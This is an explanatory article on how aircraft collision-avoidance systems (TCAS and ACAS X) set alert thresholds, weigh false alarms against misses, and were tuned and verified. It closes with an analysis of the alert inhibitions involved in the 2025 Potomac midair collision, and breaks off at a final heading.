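An alert normally requires both times to fall below a limit. Aircraft that approach each other very slowly could get dangerously near while the times are still above that limit, so TCAS also applies fixed limits on distance and difference in altitude.

The crew usually gets a traffic advisory first. A voice announces "traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft but do not manoeuvre. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory (RA) follows, with an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The time limits increase with altitude, from 20 to 48 seconds for a traffic advisory and from 15 to 35 seconds for an RA. To reduce unnecessary alerts, TCAS also estimates how far apart the aircraft will pass horizontally and withholds the RA if the distance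 is large enough.

To choose an instruction, TCAS compares a climb with a descent, assuming that the pilot starts to respond within 5 seconds. It picks the one that gives more vertical separation, and then the gentlest instruction that gives enough. It never recommends a turn, because its measurements of the other aircraft's bearing are too inaccurate. If both aircraft have TCAS, a data link ensures that they aren't both told to climb.

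### A climb that stops in time

Suppose one airliner is flying level at 16,000 feet. A second is climbing towards it at 3,000 feet per minute, with clearance from a controller to level off at 15,000 feet. They are closing at 720 knots, or one nautical mile every 5 seconds.

At this height, the limits are 45 seconds for a traffic advisory and 30 seconds for an RA. When the aircraft are 9 miles apart, the lower one is passing 13,750 feet and both times are 45 seconds, so the upper crew gets a traffic advisory. Fifteen seconds later, the aircraft are 6 miles apart and the lower one is at 14,500 feet. Both times are now 30 seconds, and the straight-line projection ends in a collision.

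TCAS has no information about the controller's clearance. It can delay the upper aircraft's RA by up to 5 seconds in case the lower aircraft starts to level off, but its estimates lag behind sudden changes. If the estimates still show the lower aircraft climbing fast after the delay, the upper crew gets an instruction to climb. If they respond as TCAS assumes, they will be about 460 feet higher when the aircraft pass. The lower crew levels off at 15,000 feet as planned, so the legal gap of 1,000 feet grows to about 1,460 feet.

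At 1,500 feet per minute, the lower aircraft would reach the 30-second limit only 750 feet below the other's altitude, and it levels off before then. The FAA therefore advises pilots, when it is safe and practical, to climb or descend no faster than that in the last 2,000 feet before their assigned altitude. The slower rate makes harmless level-offs look less like collision courses, which moves the harmless and hazardous curves apart without changing the detector.

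### The path nobody sees

The alert in this example looks false because the lower aircraft levelled off. But if that aircraft also had TCAS, its crew may have received an RA to level off, in which case nobody could be certain they would have levelled off without it.

Winder and Kuchar point out that an alert changes what happens next, so nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A radar recording can't show this either, because it includes the pilots' response. But calculating a hit rate or false-alarm rate requires sorting occasions into hazardous and harmless ones. A doctor can check a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy, but after a successful collision alert there is no comparable way to check whether the aircraft would have collided without it.

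Pilots don't always obey alerts, but the alerts they disobey are a biased sample for estimating how often alerts are false. Kuchar and Drumm report that only 13% of responses to climb instructions around Boston in 2005–06 were as fast and strong as TCAS assumes. Another 63% were in the right direction but slower or weaker, and 24% were in the wrong direction. According to the FAA, most failures to respond occur because pilots can see the other aircraft or are making visual approaches to parallel runways. Alerts that pilots ignore are therefore probably false more often than alerts they obey.

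Disobeying an RA can also be fatal. In July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, a controller told a Russian airliner's crew to descend just as their TCAS issued an RA to climb. They descended, and so did the crew of a cargo jet, following their own RA. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

### Four meanings of "false"

People mean different things by a false alert, so some cases would remain disputed even if we knew exactly what would have happened without the alert. The table applies four definitions to the upper aircraft's alert. In one column, the lower aircraft would have levelled off correctly without any alert, and in the other it would have overshot its assigned altitude by 300 feet.

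| An alert is false if... | Would have passed 1,000 feet below | Would have passed 700 feet below |
|---|---|---|
| there would have been no collision without it | False | False |
| the aircraft would have kept their required separation without it | False | True |
| the information at the time did not justify it | Depends on whose information counts | Same answer as for 1,000 feet |
| the operator judges it wrong | Depends on the operator | Probably true |

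Winder and Kuchar use the collision definition for a "false alarm". That definition fits the purpose of TCAS, but it treats a pass at 700 feet the same as one at 10,000 feet. The separation definition fits the controller's job, which is to keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically or several miles apart horizontally.

If we judge an alert by the information available at the time, both columns must get the same answer, because the two flights were identical when the alert sounded. The straight-line projection justified an alert, but a controller who knew about the clearance could reasonably disagree. Under this definition, giving TCAS the clearance could make a justified alert unjustified, although nothing about the flights had changed. A designer could therefore make more alerts "justified" by giving the system less information.

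Winder and Kuchar call an alert "perceived incorrect" if an operator believes, at the time or afterwards, that the available information should have led to a better decision. An upper crew that had heard the clearance over the radio might judge the alert this way, while a crew in cloud, with only a climbing symbol on the display, might be grateful for it. The operator can be mistaken and dismiss an alert that prevented a collision. This definition is the most useful for predicting the cry-wolf effect, but it is a poor measure of how many collisions TCAS prevents.

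### What US monitoring found

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) used recordings of more than 100,000 TCAS encounters in 21 busy areas around US airports. More than 80% of the alerts occurred during normal operations.

| Situation | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Visual separation of 500 feet vertically | 51% |
| Traffic circling an airport to land | 15% |
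| Approaches to parallel runways | 12% |
| Controlled separation of 1,000 feet vertically | 6% |
| Other | 16% |

The level-off example belongs to the 6%. The largest group involves encounters between airliners and small aircraft whose pilots navigate by sight, where 500 feet is a normal vertical separation. When two level aircraft meet head-on at about 8,000 feet, TCAS issues an RA if they are less than about 600 feet apart vertically, so a normal pass at 500 feet triggers one every time. Many of these alerts only tell the crew to keep doing what they are doing and so cause little disruption. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) reports that some aviation organizations want fewer RAs, especially where people perceive them as unnecessary.

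The number of such alerts depends on local traffic as well as on TCAS. Kuchar and Drumm counted 1,725 RAs around Boston in about 190 days, or one per 116 flight hours. That rate was typically ten times the rate around European airports, where visual separation is less common.

Under the collision definition, almost all RAs are false. Kuchar and Drumm put the risk for jet airliners at one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours. If TCAS prevents nine in ten collisions, roughly what the FAA's safety studies suggest for near collisions, the rate without it would be one per 10 million hours. At Boston's alert rate, that is about one collision for every 86,000 RAs. This estimate is crude because it combines a worldwide collision rate with an unusually high local alert rate. But even at a tenth of Boston's alert rate, only about one RA in 9,000 would be needed to prevent a collision.

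A small change in the definition of a hazard can greatly change the share of alerts counted as unnecessary. In Carpenter and Kuchar's simulations, more than 80% of the unnecessary alerts involved aircraft that would have passed within 1,000 feet of each other. If every such pass counted as a hazard, instead of only those within 500 feet, the unnecessary share of the same alerts would fall from about half to about a tenth.

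### Simulating the missing path

Engineers can estimate what would have happened by simulating many encounters with and without TCAS. Holland and colleagues did this with millions of encounters, generated from a statistical model of nine months of US radar data. They counted near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. There were 3.6% as many with TCAS as without it, and TCAS itself induced a little under half of those that remained.

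This comparison measures the benefit of TCAS without classifying any individual alert. A simulation of the level-off might show that 999 of 1,000 similar climbs stop in time, but it would not show whether this crew would have been the exception. The result also depends on the model of how pilots fly and respond. Holland and colleagues used the standard model of pilot response, but few of the Boston pilots responded to climb instructions as TCAS assumes, so the real benefit is probably smaller than the 3.6% suggests.

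### Scoring the decision by its risk

Another approach is to judge an alert by the probability of a collision when it sounded, using the rule from the first section. If a collision is as bad as 100,000 unneeded RAs, an alert is justified when the probability of a collision without it exceeds about 1 in 100,000.

If 1 in 1,000 climbs with the same speed and position would end in a collision, the alert in the example was a good decision, even though the lower aircraft levelled off. If the clearance reduces the probability to 1 in a million, an alert from a system with access to the clearance would be a bad decision, whatever the lower crew did next.

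To use this method, people must agree on how harmful each type of error is and what information the system should have had. They also need accurate probabilities, which have to come from a model or from similar encounters without alerts. They can judge a single alert without knowing what path the aircraft would have taken had there been no alert, but not knowing this still makes the probabilities hard to check.

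### Grading how dangerous the event was

In 2000, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, proposed replacing the division between hazardous and harmless events with a scale. Each event gets a value s, from 0 for entirely harmless to 1 for a full hazard. The response gets a value r, from 0 for silence to 1 for a full alert. An event can then be partly a hit and partly a false alarm:

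- hit = the smaller of s and r
- miss = s − r, or 0 if that is negative
- false alarm = r − s, or 0 if that is negative
- correct rejection = the smaller of 1 − s and 1 − r

The four values add up to 1. When a yes-or-no alert sounds, r is 1, so the event is a hit to degree s and a false alarm to degree 1 − s.

Parasuraman and colleagues illustrate the scale with the horizontal distance between two aircraft, which must legally be at least 5 nautical miles. A collision scores 1 and a pass at 5 nautical miles scores 0.9. The table uses their values for four encounters and adds an invented system that alerts in the first two.

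| Closest distance | s | Alert | Ordinary theory | Fuzzy theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 miles | 0.94 | Yes | Hit | 0.94 hit, 0.06 false alarm |
| 6 miles | 0.87 | Yes | False alarm | 0.87 hit, 0.13 false alarm |
| 10 miles | 0.50 | No | Correct rejection | 0.50 miss, 0.50 correct rejection |
| 16 miles | 0.08 | No | Correct rejection | 0.08 miss, 0.92 correct rejection |

In ordinary signal detection theory, the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is 33%, because one of the three legal passes triggered an alert. The fuzzy hit rate is the sum of the hit values divided by the sum of s, which is 1.81/2.39, or 76%. The fuzzy false-alarm rate is 0.19/1.61, or 12%. In the fuzzy version, the alert at 6 miles counts mostly as a hit, and the lack of an alert at 10 miles counts partly as a miss.

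For the level-off, someone would have to make a similar scale for vertical distance. If a pass at 1,000 feet scored 0.3, the resolution advisory (RA) would be 0.3 of a hit and 0.7 of a false alarm. A traffic advisory, counted as a response of 0.5, would be only 0.2 of a false alarm.

These scores depend heavily on the scale, and Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge that such scales can seem somewhat arbitrary. They also warn that the method can be unfair to a system that can only alert or stay silent. For example, if s is 0.6, alerting is the better choice, but it still counts as 0.4 of a false alarm. Also, s is not a probability, so a value of 0.87 for a 6-mile pass doesn't mean the aircraft had an 87% chance of colliding.

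Fuzzy theory handles near misses better than a strict cut-off, but it doesn't reveal the paths the aircraft would have flown without the alert. If s depends on how close they would have come, someone still has to simulate that distance when the pilots have obeyed the alert.

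## ACAS X: alert thresholds computed from costs and probabilities

For ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), the successor to TCAS, engineers specify how aircraft are likely to move and a penalty for each outcome. A computer then works out when alerting has a lower expected penalty than staying silent, so engineers don't set how many seconds before closest approach an alert should sound.

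The FAA began formal research on ACAS X in 2009, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory did much of the design. One motive was that TCAS had become very hard to change. Its rules depend on each other so closely that version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, even though it made few changes, according to Holland and colleagues.

### Deciding again every second

The cost rule in the first section treats an alert as a single choice. But a collision avoidance system chooses again every second, and if it doesn't alert now, it may still be able to later. The standard model for such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of states (here, the heights and speeds of two aircraft), the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the costs. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how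 the aircraft got there.

Solving the problem means finding, for each state, the action with the lowest expected total cost. Dynamic programming does this by working backwards from the moment the aircraft pass each other, when the cost of every state is known. For each state one step earlier, the computer takes each action in turn, averages the costs of the states it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the cost of the action itself. It keeps the action with the lowest total, along with that total, and moves back another step.

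This avoids tracing every possible path. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that the real problem has more possible paths than there are particles in the universe, but that a desktop computer could solve it in about 10 minutes.

### A grid to work by hand

Suppose two aircraft will pass each other in three time steps, and only one of them has the system. Its height relative to the other aircraft is measured in blocks of 200 feet. If the aircraft are level when they pass, they collide, which costs 1,000. Passing at any other relative height costs nothing. Each step spent under an instruction to climb or descend costs 20.

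With no instruction, the aircraft stays in its block half the time, drifts up one block a quarter of the time, and drifts down one block a quarter of the time. An instruction to climb shifts each outcome up one block, so the aircraft rises one block half the time, two blocks a quarter of the time, and stays in its block a quarter of the time. An instruction to descend shifts each outcome down one block instead.

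With one step left and the aircraft level, silence leads to a collision half the time, for an expected cost of 500. Climbing lowers the chance of a collision to a quarter, so its expected cost is 250 plus 20, or 270. If the aircraft is already 200 feet above, the expected cost is 250 for silence and 20 for climbing, because a climb from there can't end in a collision.

With two steps left, the costs just calculated replace the collision cost. From level, staying silent has an expected cost of ½ × 270 + ½ × 20 = 145. Climbing has an expected cost of ¼ × 270 + ½ × 20 + 20 = 97.5, where the final 20 is the cost of the alert. Each square of the table gives the action with the lowest expected cost, and that cost rounded to a whole number.

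| Height relative to the other aircraft | 3 steps left | 2 steps left | 1 step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ft above | Silence, 9 | Silence, 5 | Silence, 0 |
| 200 ft above | Climb, 29 | Climb, 25 | Climb, 20 |
| Level | Climb or descend, 58 | Climb or descend, 98 | Climb or descend, 270 |
| 200 ft below | Descend, 29 | Descend, 25 | Descend, 20 |
| 400 ft below | Silence, 9 | Silence, 5 | Silence, 0 |

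The alert threshold is the edge of the block of nine squares in the middle. Nobody chose it directly, and it moves when the costs change. The next table shows where alerting is the lowest-cost action if the cost of an alert doubles or quadruples.

| Cost of an alert | 3 steps left | 2 steps left | 1 step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Level, and 200 ft above or below | Level, and 200 ft above or below | Level, and 200 ft above or below |
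| 40 | Only 200 ft above or below | Level, and 200 ft above or below | Level, and 200 ft above or below |
| 80 | Nowhere | Level, and 200 ft above or below | Level, and 200 ft above or below |

The first square where the system stops alerting is the one where the aircraft are level with three steps left. At an alert cost of 40, the system stays silent there but still alerts when the aircraft are 200 feet apart. If no alert ever sounded, the chance of a collision would be 31% from the level square and 23% from the other. No single collision probability could serve as the system's threshold, because it alerts at the lower risk but not at the higher one.

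The system waits because more evidence is coming. When the aircraft is 200 feet above the other one, the right direction is already clear. When the two are level, half the time the aircraft will drift up or down on its own in the next step, and an instruction to keep going that way will then work better than one given now. The expected cost is 91 for waiting and 101 for climbing at once. If the system had to commit now to either staying silent or climbing for all three steps, it would climb, because the expected cost would be 313 for silence and 136 for climbing.

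Waiting longer to alert increases the risk of collision. For an aircraft that starts level, raising the alert cost from 20 to 40 cuts the average time spent under an instruction from 2.1 steps to 1.5, but nearly doubles the chance of a collision, from 1.6% to 3.1%.

Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted a simplified version of the real problem, and the same gap appears there. When two level aircraft are at nearly the same height, the computed logic delays the alert until it is clearer which one will end up higher. TCAS does not delay the alert, and the result surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

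### Silence in the last seconds

Their plot also shows no alerts in the last five seconds, even when the aircraft are heading straight for each other. This simplified version assumes that every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, so a later alert can't change the outcome and only adds the cost of alerting. In the grid, if the pilot needed one full step to respond, not alerting would be the lowest-cost action everywhere in the last column, including the square where half of all encounters end in a collision.

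That is correct only if the assumption about pilots is. Some pilots respond faster, and when the model allows for immediate responses, the computed logic still issues alerts later in an encounter. The model behind the actual ACAS X spreads the probability over a wide range of response delays.

### What the aircraft carries

The real grid is much larger, with dimensions that include the height difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, their horizontal distance and relative motion, and the instruction already in force. Engineers do the heavy computation on the ground and load the result onto the aircraft as a table, which took up about 300 megabytes in 2012. They can change the logic by computing a new table, without changing the software. Once a second in flight, the onboard computer estimates where the aircraft are, looks up the costs of each possible instruction, and interpolates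 between the nearest grid points. It also adds some scores for matters the table leaves out, such as coordination with another equipped aircraft.

ACAS X keeps a set of possible positions and speeds, each with a weight, whereas TCAS tracks one best guess. The possibilities move closer together as the evidence improves, and the computer can average the costs over the set. For example, in the grid with an alert cost of 40 and three steps left, suppose the sensors can't tell whether the aircraft is 200 feet above the other or 200 feet below. If either position were certain, an alert would have the lowest cost. With half the weight on each, an instruction to climb has an average cost of 94, because it is the wrong direction half the time, while silence has an average cost of 61.

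ACAS X also has more costs than the grid. A near mid-air collision has a very large cost. Starting an alert has a small one, which grows with the difference between the aircraft's current motion and the instructed motion. There are separate costs for strengthening an instruction (from a climb of 1,500 feet per minute to one of 2,500, for example) and for reversing it from a climb to a descent. Ending an alert earns a small reward, to discourage unnecessarily long alerts.

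### Nine rounds of tuning

Holland and colleagues describe how the team settled on these costs. In 15 months the team produced nine versions of the logic. They ran each one through the simulated encounters and the US recordings of TCAS alerts, compared it with TCAS, listed the behaviour they disliked, and changed the costs to discourage it.

The first version of ACAS X was theoretically safer than TCAS, but it would have alarmed pilots because it reversed its instructions nearly five times as often. In one encounter it reversed them ten times in 21 seconds, and the aircraft still came too close. The team raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of any second reversal infinite.

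Banning reversals would not have worked, because a reversal is sometimes the only way to avoid a collision. At Überlingen, one crew descended against its instruction to climb. Kochenderfer and colleagues think that reversing the other crew's instruction would have prevented the collision, but TCAS at the time did not allow it.

The first three versions also gave fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more of the disruptive alerts that require a crew to climb or descend. The team raised the general cost of alerting and added a cost for departing from the aircraft's current vertical speed. Milder alerts, such as an instruction to level off, then replaced many of the disruptive ones. Crews often intended to level off anyway.

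The table compares the final version with TCAS. The risk ratio is the number of near mid-air collisions with the system as a percentage of the number without it.

| | TCAS | ACAS X, ninth version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 3.60% | 1.48% |
| Near collisions that the system induced | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Near collisions that it failed to prevent | 1.90% | 0.67% |

(The two parts for TCAS add up to 3.52%, and Holland and colleagues don't explain the difference.) Disruptive alerts fell by 28%. Alerts overall fell by 59% according to the paper's abstract and summary table, but by 50% according to its results section.

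In these simulations, ACAS X reduced both kinds of error using the same transponder data as TCAS, without new evidence like the terrain map in ground proximity warnings. The improvement came from predicting aircraft movement with a statistical model instead of a straight line, and from choosing the timing and the instruction together.

For example, ACAS X does not alert in the head-on passes at 500 feet that always trigger TCAS. Across the recorded encounters of this type, alerts fell by 67%. The remaining alerts seem to come from imprecise flying, genuine mistakes and noisy measurements.

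However, ACAS X strengthened its instructions 6% more often than TCAS, because it starts with the mildest instruction that should work and strengthens it if the gap keeps closing. TCAS more often starts with a strong instruction and relaxes it later. In the recorded encounters, TCAS weakened a climb or descent to a level-off more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X.

Even so, very few of ACAS X's alerts would be needed to prevent a collision. If it gave 59% fewer alerts than TCAS and kept all the needed ones, the rough estimate for Boston would improve from one needed alert in 86,000 to about one in 35,000.

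### Optimal for which costs, and in which sky?

Engineers call the table optimal, which is true in a narrow sense. Given the model and the costs, no other choice of actions has a lower expected cost, except for errors caused by the coarseness of the grid. The team adjusted the costs until experts liked the resulting alerts, so the costs don't measure harm worked out beforehand. The infinite cost for a second reversal is a rule written as a cost, since as a literal estimate of harm it would make a second reversal worse than a collision.

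With this method, people must still decide how many needless alerts they would accept to prevent one collision. They express that judgment in a short list of numbers that can be inspected and changed, and the method applies each change consistently across millions of states. This is an advantage over rules that take six years to revise.

The alert thresholds depend on the traffic model as well as the costs. In the version that Kochenderfer and colleagues tested in 2012, ACAS X issued 2,783 more alerts than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways, an increase of more than a third. The designers had left these approaches out of the model because such approaches are seldom dangerous, so the computed logic issued alerts during ordinary landings. The remedy was a separate table for parallel approaches.

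Safety estimates also depend on the simulated traffic. TCAS itself had a risk ratio of about 9% in the 2012 evaluation, but 3.6% in an evaluation a year later. Most of the difference presumably comes from the encounters and assumptions, since TCAS had not become more than twice as safe in a year.

Two choices about the recorded encounters also favour ACAS X. TCAS had alerted in all of them, so the count could not include alerts that ACAS X would give where TCAS would have stayed silent. The team also used the same recordings to tune the costs and to report the final results.

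EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) tested a newer version of ACAS Xa on simulated European encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. It also used a set of recorded encounters that included any in which either system would have alerted. Alerts still fell by about 60%, so the reduction does not seem to be an artefact of the American sample.

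The safety gain was much smaller. When pilots followed their instructions, ACAS X was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast its satellite position. When one of the two pilots ignored the instruction, the gain was about 47%. The second case may resemble everyday flying, given how the Boston pilots responded to climb instructions.

EUROCONTROL also lists areas in which TCAS did better. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS was slightly more effective when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and both crews obeyed. TCAS also alerted in 97% of very close encounters, compared with 85% for ACAS X, a difference that would appear on an ROC graph as a lower hit rate for ACAS X. In all the very close encounters where ACAS X did not alert, the aircraft converged very slowly, and the simulations showed no harm to safety. EUROCONTROL considers the missing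 alerts inseparable from ACAS X's lower alert rate, and recommends telling pilots in training that some very close encounters will not trigger an instruction.

### Checking the table for flaws

Simulations sample the encounters that designers expect, but Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) looked for mistakes anywhere in the table. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, they worked out a "safe region" for each instruction, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the instruction cannot come too close to the other aircraft, as long as that aircraft flies straight. They used theorem-proving software to prove that the regions were correct, then compared them with the table's choice at each of its roughly 649 billion grid points.

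With a pilot delay of three seconds, the choice was either safe or impossible to improve at 97.7% of the points. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, a different choice would have been provably safe.

In one case, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another, 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet away, is descending at the same rate. Without an alert, they would swap heights and pass about 1,000 feet apart. The first aircraft levels off in response to the table's instruction, "do not climb". The other keeps descending towards it, and about 20 seconds later they pass 67 feet apart vertically. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would pass, which the designers then worked to improve.

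The 2.3% is the share of grid points flagged, with each point counted equally however rarely aircraft reach it, so it is not an accident rate. The check also assumes that the crew follows the first instruction forever, whereas ACAS X would often correct it a few seconds later. Some flagged points result from deliberate delay, since a system that penalizes alerts will sometimes delay them. The check is in effect another detector with a low threshold, and Jeannin and colleagues describe some of its results as false alarms.

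It can also miss flaws. It covered only the grid points, not the interpolated values between them, left out the scores the computer adds in flight, and did not allow the other aircraft to turn or change its vertical speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, removed the last restriction. They treated the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may make things worse, perhaps out of confusion. They proved that from certain starting conditions the first pilot can always avoid a collision, provided the other aircraft can manoeuvre only so sharply. No such proof is possible against an aircraft that is strictly more agile.

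### Approval and airline use

ACAS X is a family of systems. ACAS Xa replaces TCAS on airliners, ACAS Xo adds special tables for operations such as parallel approaches, ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft, and ACAS Xp is for small aircraft that can't carry the full equipment. Pilots who change from TCAS to ACAS Xa get the same displays and spoken instructions.

According to Bianco's May 2026 article, *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE finished the technical standard for ACAS Xa in September 2018, and ICAO added the system to its international standards in November 2022. The FAA has also approved it, but Europe took longer. European Union rules left no room for ACAS Xa until 10 March 2025, when a new regulation came into force (European Union, 2025). Large aircraft can now carry either ACAS Xa or TCAS version 7.1, so no airline has to switch.

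Adoption has been slower than planners hoped. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which coordinates European air traffic research, once expected airlines to start fitting the system voluntarily between 2020 and 2023. The European ATM Master Plan now lists the end of 2025 for first use and the end of 2035 for full use. Bianco writes that ACAS Xa has been flying on commercial aircraft for years and is replacing TCAS as airlines renew their avionics, but doesn't name any airlines or say how many aircraft have it.

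EUROCONTROL asked for monitoring of the system in service, partly because its simulations used traffic from 2015–2018 and could miss risks in future operations. Nobody seems to have published alert rates from airline flights yet, so the reduction in alerts of about 60% comes only from simulations and replayed recordings. It should be fairly easy to confirm, since aircraft with the old and new systems share the same airspace and alerts are frequent enough to count. The safety gain will be much harder to confirm. If the rate with TCAS is one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours, even 300 million hours without a collision would show, with 95% confidence, only that ACAS X is no worse than TCAS.

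## Switching alerts off by context: the 2025 Washington midair collision

Neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa issues instructions to climb or descend when the aircraft is close to the ground, however near another aircraft comes. Engineers call this kind of rule an inhibition, and it amounts to a threshold that depends on context. Designers raise the threshold so high that nothing triggers the alert in flight phases, altitude bands or configurations where most alerts would be false or the response would be dangerous.

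### When silence is the better setting

Suppose a collision detector has a d′ of 3 both in cruise and on final approach. In cruise, 1 in 1,000 of the close passes it evaluates would end in a collision, and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. Those are the figures from the first section, so the best threshold is 1.5.

Aircraft on final approach routinely pass close to each other by design, so suppose only 1 pass in 100,000 is a real hazard. A false alarm also does more harm there, because the crew may abandon a landing. If it does 20 times as much harm as in cruise, a miss is only as bad as 50 false alarms. The table compares the total harm from each setting, in units of one false alarm in that phase of flight.

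| | Cruise | Final approach |
|---|---|---|
| Close passes, including 100 hazards | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Cost with a threshold of 1.5 | 13,400 | 668,000 |
| Cost of silence | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Best threshold | 1.5 | 4.03 |
| Cost at the best threshold | 13,400 | 4,500 |

With the cruise threshold, 93 of the 100 hazards on approach would trigger an alert, but so would about 668,000 harmless passes, or about 7,200 for each true alert. On approach, 50 false alerts are as bad as one miss, so it is much better to keep the alerts silent. In cruise, there are only 72 false alerts for each true one, well below the 1,000 that would be as bad as a miss there.

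On approach, a threshold of 4.03 would catch 15 of the 100 hazards and lower the total cost by only about 10% compared with switching the alert off. A designer might reasonably prefer a simple rule that switches the alert off, even though it gives no alert for any of the 100 hazards.

The answer changes if the detector improves. With a d′ of 5, the best threshold on approach catches 84 of the hazards with about 290 false alarms, for a total cost of 1,100, compared with 5,000 if the alert stays silent. An inhibition that made sense with an early sensor can therefore become a mistake as sensors improve, unless someone reviews it.

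### Inhibition rules in the cockpit

TCAS changes its time limits in steps, which the FAA's booklet calls sensitivity levels.

| Height | Time limit for a traffic advisory | Time limit for a resolution advisory (RA) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft | 20 s | No RA |
| 1,000–2,350 ft | 25 s | 15 s |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s |
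| Above 20,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s |

Aircraft fly closer together near an airport, and they turn and level off more often. A long warning time there would therefore produce many alerts about aircraft that were about to change course anyway.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists further limits. TCAS does not tell pilots to descend when they are below about 1,100 feet above the ground, where there is little room to do so. All RAs stop at 900 feet on the way down and resume at 1,100 feet on the way up. The gap keeps RAs from switching on and off in an aircraft flying at about 1,000 feet. Spoken traffic advisories stop at 400 feet on the way down and resume at 600 feet on the way up, although "TRAFFIC" still appears on the display. An airliner approaching at 140 knots takes a little over a minute to descend the last 900 feet.

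*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) describes the RA limits as a trade-off to minimize nuisance alerts. Some of those alerts occurred when aircraft waiting on the ground to take off set off RAs in arriving aircraft. Modern transponders can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, so TCAS could now exclude many of these waiting aircraft, but according to the NTSB, nobody adjusted the limits.

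Take-off rules have a different purpose, which is to keep crews from stopping a fast, heavy aircraft over a minor fault. Such a stop may send the aircraft off the end of the runway, so a needless alert is unusually dangerous at that point. On Airbus airliners, the warning system therefore holds back less important alerts from 80 knots on the runway until the aircraft reaches 1,500 feet or has been airborne for two minutes. The delay does little harm because the alert appears afterwards if the fault is still there, but a collision alert can't be delayed in this way.

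Ground proximity warnings depend on the aircraft's configuration, which is a clue to what the crew intends. On Honeywell's system, a slow aircraft with its landing gear up triggers "too low, gear" below 500 feet. With the gear down but the flaps not set for landing, the limit drops to 245 feet. Neither warning sounds when the gear is down and the flaps are set for landing, and the accident near Tallahassee exposed this weakness.

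### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet with 64 people on board was approaching Washington National Airport. The controller asked its crew to switch from runway 1 to runway 33, which meant circling over the Potomac River. A US Army Black Hawk with a crew of three was flying south along the river on a charted helicopter route. A helicopter over the eastern shoreline at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to runway 33.

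The Black Hawk was above that maximum. Its altimeters probably read about 100 feet too low, so the crew may have believed they were within the limit, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), by the pilots' union ALPA. The instructor pilot twice told the controller that the crew had the jet in sight, and the controller let them stay clear of it visually. The NTSB concluded that the crew had never positively identified the jet.

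The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. All 67 people aboard died in the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 48 s | A traffic app on the helicopter crew's tablets could have shown an alert |
| 26 s | A conflict alert sounded in the control tower |
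| 20 s | The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight |
| 19 s | A traffic advisory, "Traffic, traffic", sounded in the jet at 448 feet |
| 17 s | The controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but a brief transmission from the helicopter blocked the key words |
| 1 s | The jet's crew saw the helicopter |

TCAS worked as designed. The jet was well below 900 feet, so no resolution advisory followed the traffic advisory. The traffic advisory itself came only 48 feet above the height below which TCAS mutes it. At the jet's rate of descent, it would have been silent if it had come about six seconds later.

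The advisory gave the pilots little to act on. It didn't give the helicopter's position, and they were busy lining up with a short runway at night in gusting wind. Under FAA guidance, which PSA had adopted, they had to look for the traffic but were not allowed to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone (NTSB 2026, human performance presentation).

A pilot who doesn't know about the cut-off could take the absence of an RA as a sign that the danger isn't growing. When the NTSB asked five PSA pilots about the cut-offs, only one gave the right height for RAs. The display shows "TA ONLY" when RAs are off, but the crew has to notice it and know what it means.

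The tower's alert, by contrast, sounded too often. It was audible during 18 of the controller's radio calls in the half hour before the accident, and the NTSB cites an estimate that 81% to 87% of such alerts are nuisances. Three algorithms can trigger it, but it sounds and looks the same whichever one does, so the controller has to work out how serious each conflict is. When it sounded before the collision, the controller responded in about six seconds by asking the helicopter crew a question, but gave neither crew an urgent safety alert.

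The helicopter had no collision avoidance system. The app on the tablets could produce a spoken alert, but the crew's helmets couldn't receive it, and Army pilots said they didn't watch the tablets when flying low along the river. The app also inhibits its own spoken alerts below 250 feet. The helicopter was 9 feet above that height when the alert became possible. A crew that kept to the route's 200-foot maximum would have heard no alert even with the right helmets.

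### What a lower cut-off would have done

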